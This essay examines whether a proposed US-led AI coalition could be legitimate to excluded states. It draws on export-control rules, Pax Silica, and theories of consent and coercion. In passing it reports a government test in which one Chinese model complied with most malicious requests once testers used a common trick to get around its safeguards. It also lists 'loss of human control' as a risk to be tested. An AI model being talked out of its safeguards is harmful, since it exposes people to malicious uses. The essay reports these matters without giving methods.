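# What could make governance by an AI-leading coalition legitimate to those it excludes

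## What is proposed, and who would be left out?

In 2026 the heads of two leading artificial intelligence companies urged the United States and its allies to form a coalition that would set rules for AI well beyond its own membership. Its supporters describe it as a coalition of democracies, but its rules would also reach outsiders, meaning nonmember states and the people who live in them. Political theorists call the right to rule legitimacy, and they have long asked what could give one group of states the right to make rules for the rest. For this coalition, the answer depends partly on the technology, because its reach would come from controlling that technology.

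### The lead in chips and models

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by using specialised chips to process large amounts of text and other data, adjusting each model's internal numbers until it performs well. Training takes enormous computing power, or compute, and so does answering users' daily requests.

Compute matters to anyone who wants to control AI because advanced chips do not spread as easily as ideas and data. Making them depends on a few firms whose work almost nobody else can do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, names Nvidia, AMD, Micron, TSMC, Samsung and ASML among these firms, and places the supply chain in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If those governments act together, they can largely decide who gets to build frontier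 AI. The US government already uses this power through export controls, which limit the sale of goods such as advanced chips abroad and foreign access to them, and has kept the best chips from China for several years.

The resulting gap in compute is wide. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which estimates that Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, will produce 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also cites a study in which the United States would have roughly 11 times the compute of China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightens its controls. The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. Anthropic puts American systems "at least several months" ahead and concedes that such estimates are uncertain.

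Anthropic attributes the small lead, despite a large advantage in chips, to evasion of export controls. Smugglers carry chips into China, and US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Chinese firms also rent chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which US export law did not cover when Anthropic wrote in May 2026. Some practise distillation, training their own models on answers they collect from an American model through thousands of fraudulent accounts. A different explanation is that good engineers can do more with fewer chips than the controls assume. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms also takes compute, for experiments. The disagreement bears on how long any coalition could keep its lead, since a lead of a few months leaves little time to set rules.

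### What Amodei proposes

The fullest version of the idea is in the last part of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in June 2026. If progress continues for another year or two, Amodei expects something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks a nation three years behind the leader could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines of the Second World War. He also fears that such AI would let autocrats repress people more deeply and perhaps permanently. He therefore argues that democracies should lead in AI, and do so as a bloc.

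Coalition members would share advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and would deny both to others. Amodei is unclear about who those others are. In his general statement he writes of denying the supply chain "to those outside" the coalition, but in the detailed clause he refers to "adversaries". A country like Indonesia, which has not joined a US-led AI group and is not an adversary of the United States, could keep buying chips if only adversaries were denied them, but not if all outsiders were. Amodei clearly wants the existing controls on China expanded, tightened and matched by allies.

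Members would also coordinate their rules on AI's dangers, following the regime Amodei recommends for the United States. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. If members adopted compatible versions of this regime, companies would face one set of requirements instead of many, and regulators could learn from one another. Developers in non-member states would presumably have to meet the same requirements before selling to members, which would extend the rules beyond the coalition.

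The clause on benefits covers trade and regulatory policy that would spread AI's economic gains faster "within the coalition". Amodei's example is a common drug approval system, so that medicines found with AI reach patients sooner. He mentions developing countries in a single sentence, which suggests that coordinated deployment could help bring them those benefits.

Under the most far-reaching clause, mutual defence, members would defend one another with AI and against adversaries' AI. Together they would secure enough cyberdefences, AI-powered drones, AI-driven manufacturing and classified compute, and they would share intelligence gathered with AI. Another clause would require each member to renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei wants for Americans, such as a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Under a further clause, members would cooperate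 on economic policy if AI caused unemployment that spread across borders.

Amodei would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit countries "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards", which they would do in return for the large benefits of belonging. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Ideally the whole world would join. If it did not, the coalition would be well placed to contain and outcompete the regimes that stayed committed to repression. Throughout, members would make it more attractive to be inside and "less and less attractive to be outside".

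That last aim can mean two things. A coalition may become so useful that outsiders miss out by not joining, though they are no worse off than before. Or it may take away something they used to have, such as the freedom to buy chips on the open market. Amodei's plan contains both. He does not say who would write the standards, who would judge whether an applicant meets them, or whether a rejected applicant could appeal.

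### Where the idea comes from, and who gains from it

Anthropic had made much of the case in a May paper that describes two versions of 2028. In the better one, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and this lead gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules and norms of frontier AI. The lead attracts partners, who enlarge both the market for American AI and the group setting its norms, and this lengthens the lead. In the worse version, Chinese models trail by only a few months, Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across much of the Global South, and authoritarian governments shape the norms.

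The paper also argues on safety grounds that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, against 8% for American reference models. This is decent evidence about the safeguards of one Chinese model at one moment. Anthropic separately predicts that a comfortable lead would make the leaders more careful, but offers no test of this.

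The underlying bargain goes back to Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed an "entente strategy". Democracies would secure the AI supply chain, keep adversaries from key resources and gain military superiority. They would then offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in exchange for support for the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei likened the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. His 2026 essay keeps the exchange and adds common safety rules and economic cooperation.

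The proposers have a commercial stake in their proposals. Anthropic sells frontier models and competes with the Chinese labs it wants to cut off from chips. It asks Washington to clarify that distilling its models is illegal and to champion the export of American AI, and in the 2028 scenario it prefers, Chinese firms compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". Google, the parent of the AI lab Google DeepMind, also sells models and makes its own AI chips. Some of what Amodei asks for would burden his own company, above all the mandatory tests and the government's power to block a release, so self-interest does not explain the whole package. Self-interest is still a reason to seek outside confirmation of the facts the case rests on, particularly the size and durability of the lead.

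### The lunch at Évian

Heads of government heard the idea on 17 June 2026, at a closed-door lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* relies largely on anonymous sources who spoke to the broadcaster CNBC. They said Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. Amodei's proposal included structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and cooperation against the use of AI in cyber operations and bioterrorism. The reported remarks do not show whether Hassabis shares Amodei's view on chips.

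Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked instead for an international forum. An OpenAI briefing says it would establish "globally accepted standards for testing", supply impartial expert analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. Altman's forum would depend on wide acceptance of its standards, whereas Amodei's coalition gets its influence from what it can withhold. The two proposals differ less on who would lead. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said that leaders from other countries in the room accepted that the United States could lead in setting standards. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition.

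Nobody made a binding commitment at the lunch, and several accounts described it as more a conversation than a negotiation. Of the companies The Next Web names as attending, only India's Sarvam AI comes from a country outside the G7.

### What already exists

While the executives argued for a coalition, the US State Department was already assembling a coalition of sorts. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

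Pax Silica has grown quickly, from seven signatories to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology think tank. Combining that timeline with the list of members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* and the ten newcomers named in Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* gives the 24 that had signed by the June summit. The last column of the table covers a second, narrower text, the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026.

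| When they signed the Pax Silica Declaration | Signatories | Those that also signed in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| At the launch, December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | All seven |
| After the launch and before the June 2026 summit | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates | India, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
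| At the June 2026 summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | None |

States sign for different reasons. Faye Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, compares the two members from Southeast Asia using a regional opinion survey. In the Philippines, 76.8% of respondents would pick the United States over China if they had to choose, and the government's signature came with a 4,000-acre industrial zone. In Singapore, 66.3% would pick China. Simanjuntak reads Singapore's signature as a way to stay on good terms with Washington, its security partner, without giving up much, while China remains one of its largest trading partners.

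The ten governments in the last column signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. It sets up five working groups, which Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists as innovation policy, the uptake of advanced AI, supply chain cooperation, protected industrial hubs, and the security of the technology itself. The signatories also agreed on definitions of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and committed to guard them against illicit transfer. The text does not name China or, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes, create tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations; any concrete measure awaits later decisions by the signatories. Open Magazine, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign a week later, but on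 25 November a Chinese state newspaper still counted only nine partners besides the United States. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish from the records how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

Pax Silica differs from Amodei's coalition in its entry criteria and its rules, and both differences matter for outsiders. Amodei would begin with democracies and require every member to reject AI-powered repression. Pax Silica recruits countries by their place in the supply chain, and its members include two monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Amodei also proposes mandatory testing, whereas Helberg told Pax Silica's second summit in June 2026 that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". On the day of that summit, 35 countries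 signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Pax Silica has so far taken up the part of Amodei's plan on supply chains but not the part on dangerous models, which outsiders might most easily welcome.

### Three kinds of outsider

Rivals are the outsiders to whom the coalition means to deny resources such as chips. China is the only one that Anthropic discusses at length, because it judges the Chinese Communist Party the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic gives a full list of adversaries or a procedure for getting off it. In principle Amodei would admit even China, but only if the party changed how it governs. Anthropic says it has no quarrel with the Chinese people, but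 a shortage of chips affects universities and hospitals as well as the army. In an official reply, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" and holds that a few countries cannot define AI governance for all of humanity. China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026.

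Non-aligned states are in a different position, because Washington wants them as partners and offers them terms. India was non-aligned until it signed the Pax Silica Declaration in February 2026. Partners like India were promised access to the "full stack" of American AI technology, so far with no licensing requirement (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). That reversed the approach of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, withdrawn in May 2025, which would have capped chip sales to most countries.

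Most of Southeast Asia has accepted the terms without joining the coalition. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia followed in February 2026. All three agreements include provisions on critical minerals. Simanjuntak argues that countries choose such deals because they bring much of the same investment and market access without a public declaration of loyalty. Membership also did not seem to guarantee supply, because in June 2026 the US government abruptly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, for partners as well as rivals, before reversing the decision.

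Countries may be finding it harder to avoid choosing a side. Helberg has denounced digital sovereignty, states' ambition to control their own digital infrastructure, as "backward and counterproductive". In August, ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reported that the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the opportunity statement to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's competing framework. If the letter went out as described, Washington was asking for exclusive loyalty from governments that had signed only a statement in favour of growth.

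The remaining outsiders, and the most numerous, are the states nobody asked. Even counting every member state of the European Union as a participant, the June signatories of Pax Silica make up only 45 of the 193 members of the United Nations. Some of the other 148 are rivals and some have bargained bilaterally, but many have little to bargain with because they have little that the supply chain needs. None of the 24 signatories in June was African. The coalition's rules would still affect the price and availability of chips in these states, the conditions on the models their hospitals and schools use, and whatever protection common testing gave them against an engineered epidemic or a wave of cyberattacks. Yet in the case for the coalition they appear mainly as recipients of benefits, in Amodei's one sentence on developing countries, or as a market that Huawei and Alibaba might win, in Anthropic's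 second scenario.

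## What would it mean for the coalition to be legitimate?

A government in Nairobi or Brasília could complain that the coalition's rules treat it unfairly, hurt its economy or breach a treaty. Even if all of that were true, the coalition might still have a right to make rules. A more basic complaint is that the coalition has no such right, and this would apply even if every rule were wise. Judging that complaint requires an account of what the right consists of and where a group of states could get it.

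### The right to rule

The most useful account is Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), which covers bodies like the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council that make rules for states without being states themselves. They distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule, and sociological legitimacy when people widely believe that it does. They define ruling as issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience, rewarding obedience, or both.

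A coalition can be legitimate in one sense without being legitimate in the other. One that supplied cheap chips might be widely accepted without having any right to govern, and one with a sound claim to govern might be distrusted because the United States led it. Opinion polls are, at most, evidence of legitimacy in the sociological sense. The Filipinos who told a regional survey that they would side with the United States over China were choosing a partner, which is not the same as granting it authority over them.

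It still matters whether people outside the coalition believe it is legitimate. People evade export controls, and stopping them takes help from customs officers, banks and data-centre operators in countries that had no part in writing the controls. If those helpers see no authority behind the rules, they will help only when it is in their interest.

Normative legitimacy gives people a reason to comply with a rule whether or not they think the rule is good. Philosophers call this a content-independent reason. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason to follow even the silly ones. If the coalition were legitimate in this sense, a Malaysian official who thought a chip rule misguided would still have a moral reason to respect it, or at least not to help companies evade it. Otherwise, the official might comply out of prudence but would not wrong the coalition by refusing.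 Buchanan and Keohane claim less for international bodies than philosophers usually claim for the state. They do not assume that a legitimate body may use force or that everyone has a duty to obey all its rules.

Legitimacy in this sense also requires less than justice does. People disagree too much about justice to make it the test of legitimacy, and progress towards justice needs working institutions, so withholding support from every imperfect one would hinder that progress. If outsiders show that the coalition splits the gains from AI unfairly, that is therefore a reason to reform it, but only extreme injustice would be a reason to reject its authority.

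Legality would not be enough to make the coalition legitimate to outsiders either. Even a flawless treaty binds only its parties, and an export rule made in Washington draws its authority from Americans. Power is an even weaker basis for legitimacy, because control of the chip supply explains why outsiders would obey but not why they should. Nor is it enough that outsiders benefit, since a shopkeeper may do quite well under a protection racket without the racket being legitimate.

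### Consent, input and output

One possible basis for a coalition's right to govern is the consent standard, under which rules bind a state only if it has freely agreed to them. Two others come from a distinction that the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf first drew in 1970. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) explains them through Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people.

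Input legitimacy comes from government by the people. Binding decisions should express the preferences of those who live under them, so that people in effect obey laws they have given themselves. By this standard, those under the coalition's rules would need a fair say in making them, though theorists dispute whether that means everyone the rules affect or only those required to obey them.

The output side of Scharpf's account is government for the people. Decisions should serve the common interest, above all by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. (The legal philosopher Joseph Raz has a related idea, that authority must help people act on reasons they already have.) The output side also has a negative half, which supporters of the coalition tend to leave out. It covers what governments must not do, and the courts, rights and checks that keep officials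 from using power for themselves or against minorities. A coalition that prevented an engineered epidemic but used its control of chips to enrich its own companies would have met only the positive half of the standard.

Scharpf had democratic states in mind, and he thought that majority rule works only among people who share enough identity to trust one another when they lose a vote. The world's population does not share such an identity. He also saw economic interdependence separating the people who make decisions from those who bear the consequences. When Germany's central bank set interest rates, it could put French workers out of a job, but French voters had no say. Under the coalition's rules, officials who answer to American voters would similarly decide whether a data centre in Johor may keep its biggest customer.

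Scharpf was wary of the obvious remedy, which is to move decisions up to a body that covers everyone they affect. Such a body will solve little if each state can veto its decisions, and if it can overrule states, it needs the shared identity that is missing.

### The complex standard

Each ground looks insufficient alone, so Buchanan and Keohane combine several into what they call the complex standard. It first requires ongoing consent, but only from democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. These states might, for example, periodically reaffirm the founding treaty. An institution without such consent is presumed illegitimate. No single democracy has a veto, because a body set up to restrain unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy if a democracy fighting such a war objected.

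The first substantive test is *minimal moral acceptability*, which means that the institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights: physical security, liberty and subsistence. The second is *comparative benefit*, which means that it must deliver the goods that justify its existence about as well as any feasible alternative. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if another arrangement would bring significantly greater benefits, could replace it without excessive transition costs and would respect basic rights. The third is *institutional integrity*, which means that its conduct must match its own procedures and goals. The paper's example of failure on this test is the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions in the 1990s to pay for food. More than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and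 his circle, and UN bodies did not follow their own rules on accountability.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether an institution passes these tests, because insiders hold the information, so the last part of the standard is openness. The institution must publish reliable information in usable form, justify its more controversial policies in public, and let critics dispute its goals and whom it answers to. Journalists, campaigners and researchers check the institution, each with a different part of the information. If it keeps refusing to cooperate with them, outsiders have reason to presume it fails the tests, much as a buyer has reason to distrust a used-car dealer who turns away the buyer's mechanic.

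The more of the three substantive tests an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. It can fall short on one and still be legitimate if the alternatives are grim and it has the will to improve.

At first sight, the standard seems to suit a coalition of democracies. China's refusal to consent would not count against the coalition, because a government that lacks legitimacy at home cannot confer it on others, and requiring everyone's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The coalition also would not need a world parliament, which the authors think is unworkable for now. They add that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states that act within institutions than from powerful states that act alone. Amodei could reasonably argue that a coalition with published rules would be safer for small countries than an unconstrained United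 States.

But the standard refers to democratic states, and some large ones are outside the coalition. Brazil and Indonesia elect their governments, and neither has signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Their ongoing consent counts as much as Canada's, and if enough such countries refused it, the coalition would be presumed illegitimate. Amodei's plan to start with like-minded democracies and admit others later postpones this problem, and the coalition's rules would already affect the others in the meantime.

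People who live under dictatorships are worse placed, since nobody consents on their behalf. Buchanan and Keohane warn that because democracies tend to be richer and their governments answer to their own voters, requiring only democracies' consent may produce accountability that works against the world's poorest. A coalition made up only of democracies would have this defect to a greater degree. It could offset the defect by opening itself to outside scrutiny, but Amodei's mutual defence clause involves classified compute and shared intelligence, so outsiders would see least of the activities they most wanted to check. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to openness, and some military secrecy would surely qualify. But if the coalition kept secret its evidence that a country's data centres were dangerous, it would be asking that country to accept the claim without being able to check it.

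Integrity could also be a problem. The stated purpose of Amodei's coalition is to protect democracy, but Pax Silica does not require its members to be democracies. If they adopted Amodei's justification without his entry conditions, their practice would clearly not match their stated purpose.

Applying the standard to the coalition stretches it somewhat, because it was designed for bodies whose major actions need the consent of states. The WTO's rules bind members, who can leave, but the coalition's outsiders would have no membership to give up, so they would seem to need more protection than the standard gives.

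Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, makes a broader criticism. He asks whether India and Iceland should count equally when democracies consent, and what happens when democracies disagree. He also asks who the comparative benefit is for. An institution to curb irregular migration might benefit governments in rich and poor countries alike but harm the migrants, so the test gives no answer until someone decides whose gains count. He traces both problems to the same mistake in the proposal, which repeatedly treats political disagreement as a lack of knowledge that more information can fix.

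The charge is a little harsh, since they name moral disagreement as a central problem and want open argument about goals as well as data. But it applies to the coalition. Washington and Brasília could share every fact about smuggled chips and still disagree about whether keeping China behind is worth the cost to Brazilian cloud companies. Openness would make their disagreement better informed, but the complex standard contains no procedure for resolving it.

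### Is the coalition only keeping its own goods?

A defender of the coalition could argue that it doesn't need legitimacy, because only rulers need a right to rule and refusing to sell something is not ruling. A company that refuses to license a patent does not govern the firms it turns away. On this view, outsiders would remain free to write their own laws, design their own chips and buy from Huawei, and no country has a right to be armed by its rivals. Buchanan and Keohane lend this argument some support when they warn against "duty dumping", the habit of assuming that an institution must provide something merely because it can and nobody else does. By that reasoning, the coalition's ability to supply the world with chips is not enough to show that it has a duty to do so.

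This argument refutes the claim that every export control amounts to domination, but how far it applies depends on the specific measure.

The simplest measure is a licence requirement. An exporter must get permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, before shipping advanced chips to certain places. China and other countries under a US arms embargo have faced this for years. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement also covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the subsidiaries operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.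 The bureau cited a high risk that chips shipped there would end up elsewhere, and it exempted buyers with American parent companies if the exporter files reports. Singapore had joined Pax Silica at its launch, and BIS announced the rule on the same day that Singapore and nine other governments signed the San Francisco Declaration.

"Its own goods" is a loose description. Nvidia owns the chips and would like to sell them, and Taiwanese factories make many of them with Dutch machines. A government withholds permission for its own companies to trade, and it does have authority over those companies. A joint refusal by several governments is harsher than a refusal by one, because a customer whom one seller turns away can usually buy from another, and the coalition aims to prevent that. Even so, the refusal does not seem to command anyone outside the coalition.

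Philosophers have argued over a close parallel, the control of borders. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), Arash Abizadeh argues that a democratic state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through procedures in which they can take part. Because border controls threaten foreigners with force, he concludes that the state owes them this justification too and has no right to set its entry policy alone. David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that coercion forces people to do a particular thing, whereas prevention closes one option and leaves others open. On this view, a state that keeps people out is preventing them rather than coercing them, provided they still have an adequate range of choices. Michael Blake had earlier argued in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) that all coercion needs justification,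 but that different kinds need different justifications. On his account, a state whose laws shape the whole of its citizens' economic lives owes them a concern for equality that it does not owe foreigners.

A refusal to sell chips is milder than a closed border on any of these views. A border guard threatens the migrant, but an export rule penalises the exporter, so an Indonesian company that cannot buy a chip faces no penalty. Abizadeh's argument therefore barely applies, and Miller would say that the company has lost one option. The refusal could still be wrong. Cutting off a hospital that already depends on a model would be cruel, and favouring buyers with American owners may be unfair. Outsiders could make those complaints without showing that anyone had usurped authority over them.

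If frontier AI became essential to medicine or defence, outsiders without it might no longer have the adequate range of choices that Miller's proviso requires.

### Selling on conditions

A coalition can also sell to outsiders on conditions, which falls between refusing them and commanding them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the United States reviews applications to sell certain chips to China. Under the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers so that nobody barred gets remote access. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have applied conditional sales much more widely. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect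 AI* describes the rule's aim as making the best models and large clusters of chips available to destinations willing to accept safety and security measures. The United States never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Read literally, Buchanan and Keohane's definition of ruling would cover these sales, because the sales attach a benefit to compliance. It would also cover a restaurant that requires shoes. But the restaurant does not claim the authority that, in their account, goes with governing. It does not say that passers-by ought to wear shoes, and anyone who objects loses only the meal. To remain a condition of sale rather than governing, a condition should likewise concern the goods, and a buyer who rejects it should lose only the goods.

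By that measure, the January conditions on China look like hard bargaining. A requirement that foreign developers pass safety tests before selling models to the coalition's members would mostly look the same, since any country may decide what enters its own market. Amodei's terms for membership go further. They require a country to renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards on police and weapons, which are matters of how it governs itself. These may be excellent demands, but whoever makes them is using access to chips to shape another country's constitution.

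That need not matter if the country can comfortably refuse, but Amodei's own forecast makes this doubtful. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak democracy hardly joins the WTO voluntarily, because staying out would seriously harm it, and that consent under such pressure confers little legitimacy. If falling three years behind in AI could leave a country as outmatched as Amodei thinks, no responsible government could decline the coalition's terms. Accepting his case for urgency therefore weakens the defence that outsiders are free to say no.

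### American law in other countries

The defence is weaker for chips that are already abroad or were never made in America. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods that companies make in other countries with certain American technology. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on its trade blacklist, after which any foundry making chips for them needed an American licence to deliver the chips. A Taiwanese company therefore needs Washington's permission to sell these developers chips it makes in Taiwan.

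The rule of 19 November 2026 does something similar for computing power that customers rent over the internet. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains how the rule works. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export law, which is roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Linked data centres count together. The control still applies after a chip's first sale, so a change of customers can trigger it, and it covers whoever now holds the chip, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

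Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Ordinary recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system, and may blacklist the people and companies involved.

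BIS presents the rule as a modest step. Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain these chips, so BIS calls requiring one for remote use a "logical extension". In its press release, BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The loophole was real, and a control that anyone could avoid by renting chips in Johor would achieve little. A defender can add that the restriction stays attached to the chip, as licence terms do to a copy of software, and that anyone who buys American hardware from now on knows the terms.

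This answer works for future buyers who have proper notice and another supplier to turn to. It does not cover an operator that bought its chips lawfully, without this restriction, and now has 90 days to seek permission for business it was already doing. It covers the Taiwanese foundry only if using American tools makes its whole output American. It cannot cover foreign governments, because they bought nothing. Malaysia's parliament may regard renting compute to Chinese firms as legal, yet Washington proposes to penalise Malaysia for failing to stop people from evading an American law.

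At this point the coalition needs a right to rule, because it is giving orders to people outside its territory who have accepted no terms from it, overriding what their own governments permit, and punishing disobedience with more than the loss of the goods. Even Miller's narrow definition of coercion seems to fit, since a country that must police its data centres or face import restrictions is under pressure to do a particular thing, not just deprived of one option. A defender might reply that America is also entitled to withhold access to its market, but then every economic sanction would be a mere refusal to trade, however precisely it dictated another country's laws, and the word "rule" would seldom apply between states.

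The United States may have a right to rule here, but somebody has to justify it, and Blake's point suggests what kind of justification is needed. Malaysians can demand a justification of the export rule, addressed to them, and a fair hearing when it is applied. They cannot demand an equal share in American politics because of one export rule, since they do not live under American law as Americans do. The public may comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Buchanan and Keohane recommend adapting such comment procedures for international bodies. But the rule took effect on the day the comment period opened, before any comment could change it.

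The complex standard does not directly require fair dealing or impartial review of decisions, as Choe (2012) points out in *Just International Normative Structure*. Choe thinks the standard describes good governance better than it identifies legitimacy. A data-centre operator that disputes how BIS counted its Chinese customers, for example, would want an impartial reviewer more than a well-published policy.

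The coalition could avoid part of the problem if other governments imposed its restrictions themselves. If Malaysia adopted the restriction in its own law, Malaysian companies would answer to their own government, and the argument would then be about how freely Malaysia had agreed.

### Force against a data centre

If a state outside the coalition let a company train a model that members thought dangerous, and controls on chips had failed, members might consider sabotaging or bombing the data centre. Amodei's plan has no clause providing for such attacks, though it would commit members to defend one another against adversaries' AI.

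The right to use force is distinct from the right to govern. A state under cyberattack from a foreign data centre may defend itself without any claim to govern the country where the data centre is located. Likewise, a body with every right to make rules would not gain a right to kill people who break them. Buchanan and Keohane built their standard for institutions that generally do not wield coercive power, so a coalition could meet it in full and still have no right to use military force.

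The case that worries AI policymakers usually falls between these two, since training a model is not itself an attack. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Buchanan and Keohane argue that military action against harms that are neither occurring nor imminent can be justified, but only within a suitable rule-governed institutional framework. *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) disputes their claim that such force may sometimes be justified. Even on Buchanan and Keohane's more permissive view, a coalition would have trouble qualifying as such a framework if it wrote the limit on training, judged from its own secret intelligence that a non-member had crossed it, and then launched the strike.

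## Can the consent of states make its rules legitimate?

The most familiar way to gain authority over someone is to get their agreement. Under Amodei's plan, sovereign states would choose to join the coalition and accept its standards in return for its benefits, so the consent standard seems to favour it. But the agreement has to be free, and Amodei also wants members to make "the costs of remaining outside it clear".

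The standard adapts consent theory, an older theory about citizens and governments. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, explains that the theory is appealing because consent protects people's freedom to choose whose authority they accept, which is different from protecting their interests. On this view, even someone born in a perfect state, one devoted entirely to its members' welfare, would owe it no allegiance before consenting. Applied to states, the theory implies that the coalition could not bind Kenya merely by showing that its testing rules were good for Kenyans.

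### What treaty law covers

International law applies a version of the consent standard to treaties. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make, change and leave treaties, a treaty gives an outside state neither duties nor rights unless that state consents. Article 35 requires the state to accept duties expressly in writing, while Article 36 presumes that it assents to rights unless it indicates otherwise. Ghana could therefore gain the use of testing laboratories under a coalition treaty without signing anything, but would not have to inspect its data centres until it accepted that duty in writing. Article 38 leaves room for an exception, since a rule requiring frontier AI testing could bind Ghana too if states in general came to accept it as customary law.

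Under the Convention, a state may escape a treaty if another party deceived it or bribed its representative, and a signature obtained by threatening the representative has no legal effect. Article 52 voids any treaty that a state obtains by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The Convention does not list economic pressure, so a government that signs because refusal would ruin its industry cannot disown the treaty on that ground.

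In a declaration that the United Nations (1969) circulated to its members, the conference that wrote the Convention condemned the use of military, political or economic pressure to coerce a state into a treaty. But the conference put the declaration in its Final Act and left Article 52 as it was, so the declaration condemns the pressure without voiding the treaties that result from it. A year later, the United Nations General Assembly recalled in a declaration that states have a duty to refrain from economic coercion aimed against another state's political independence.

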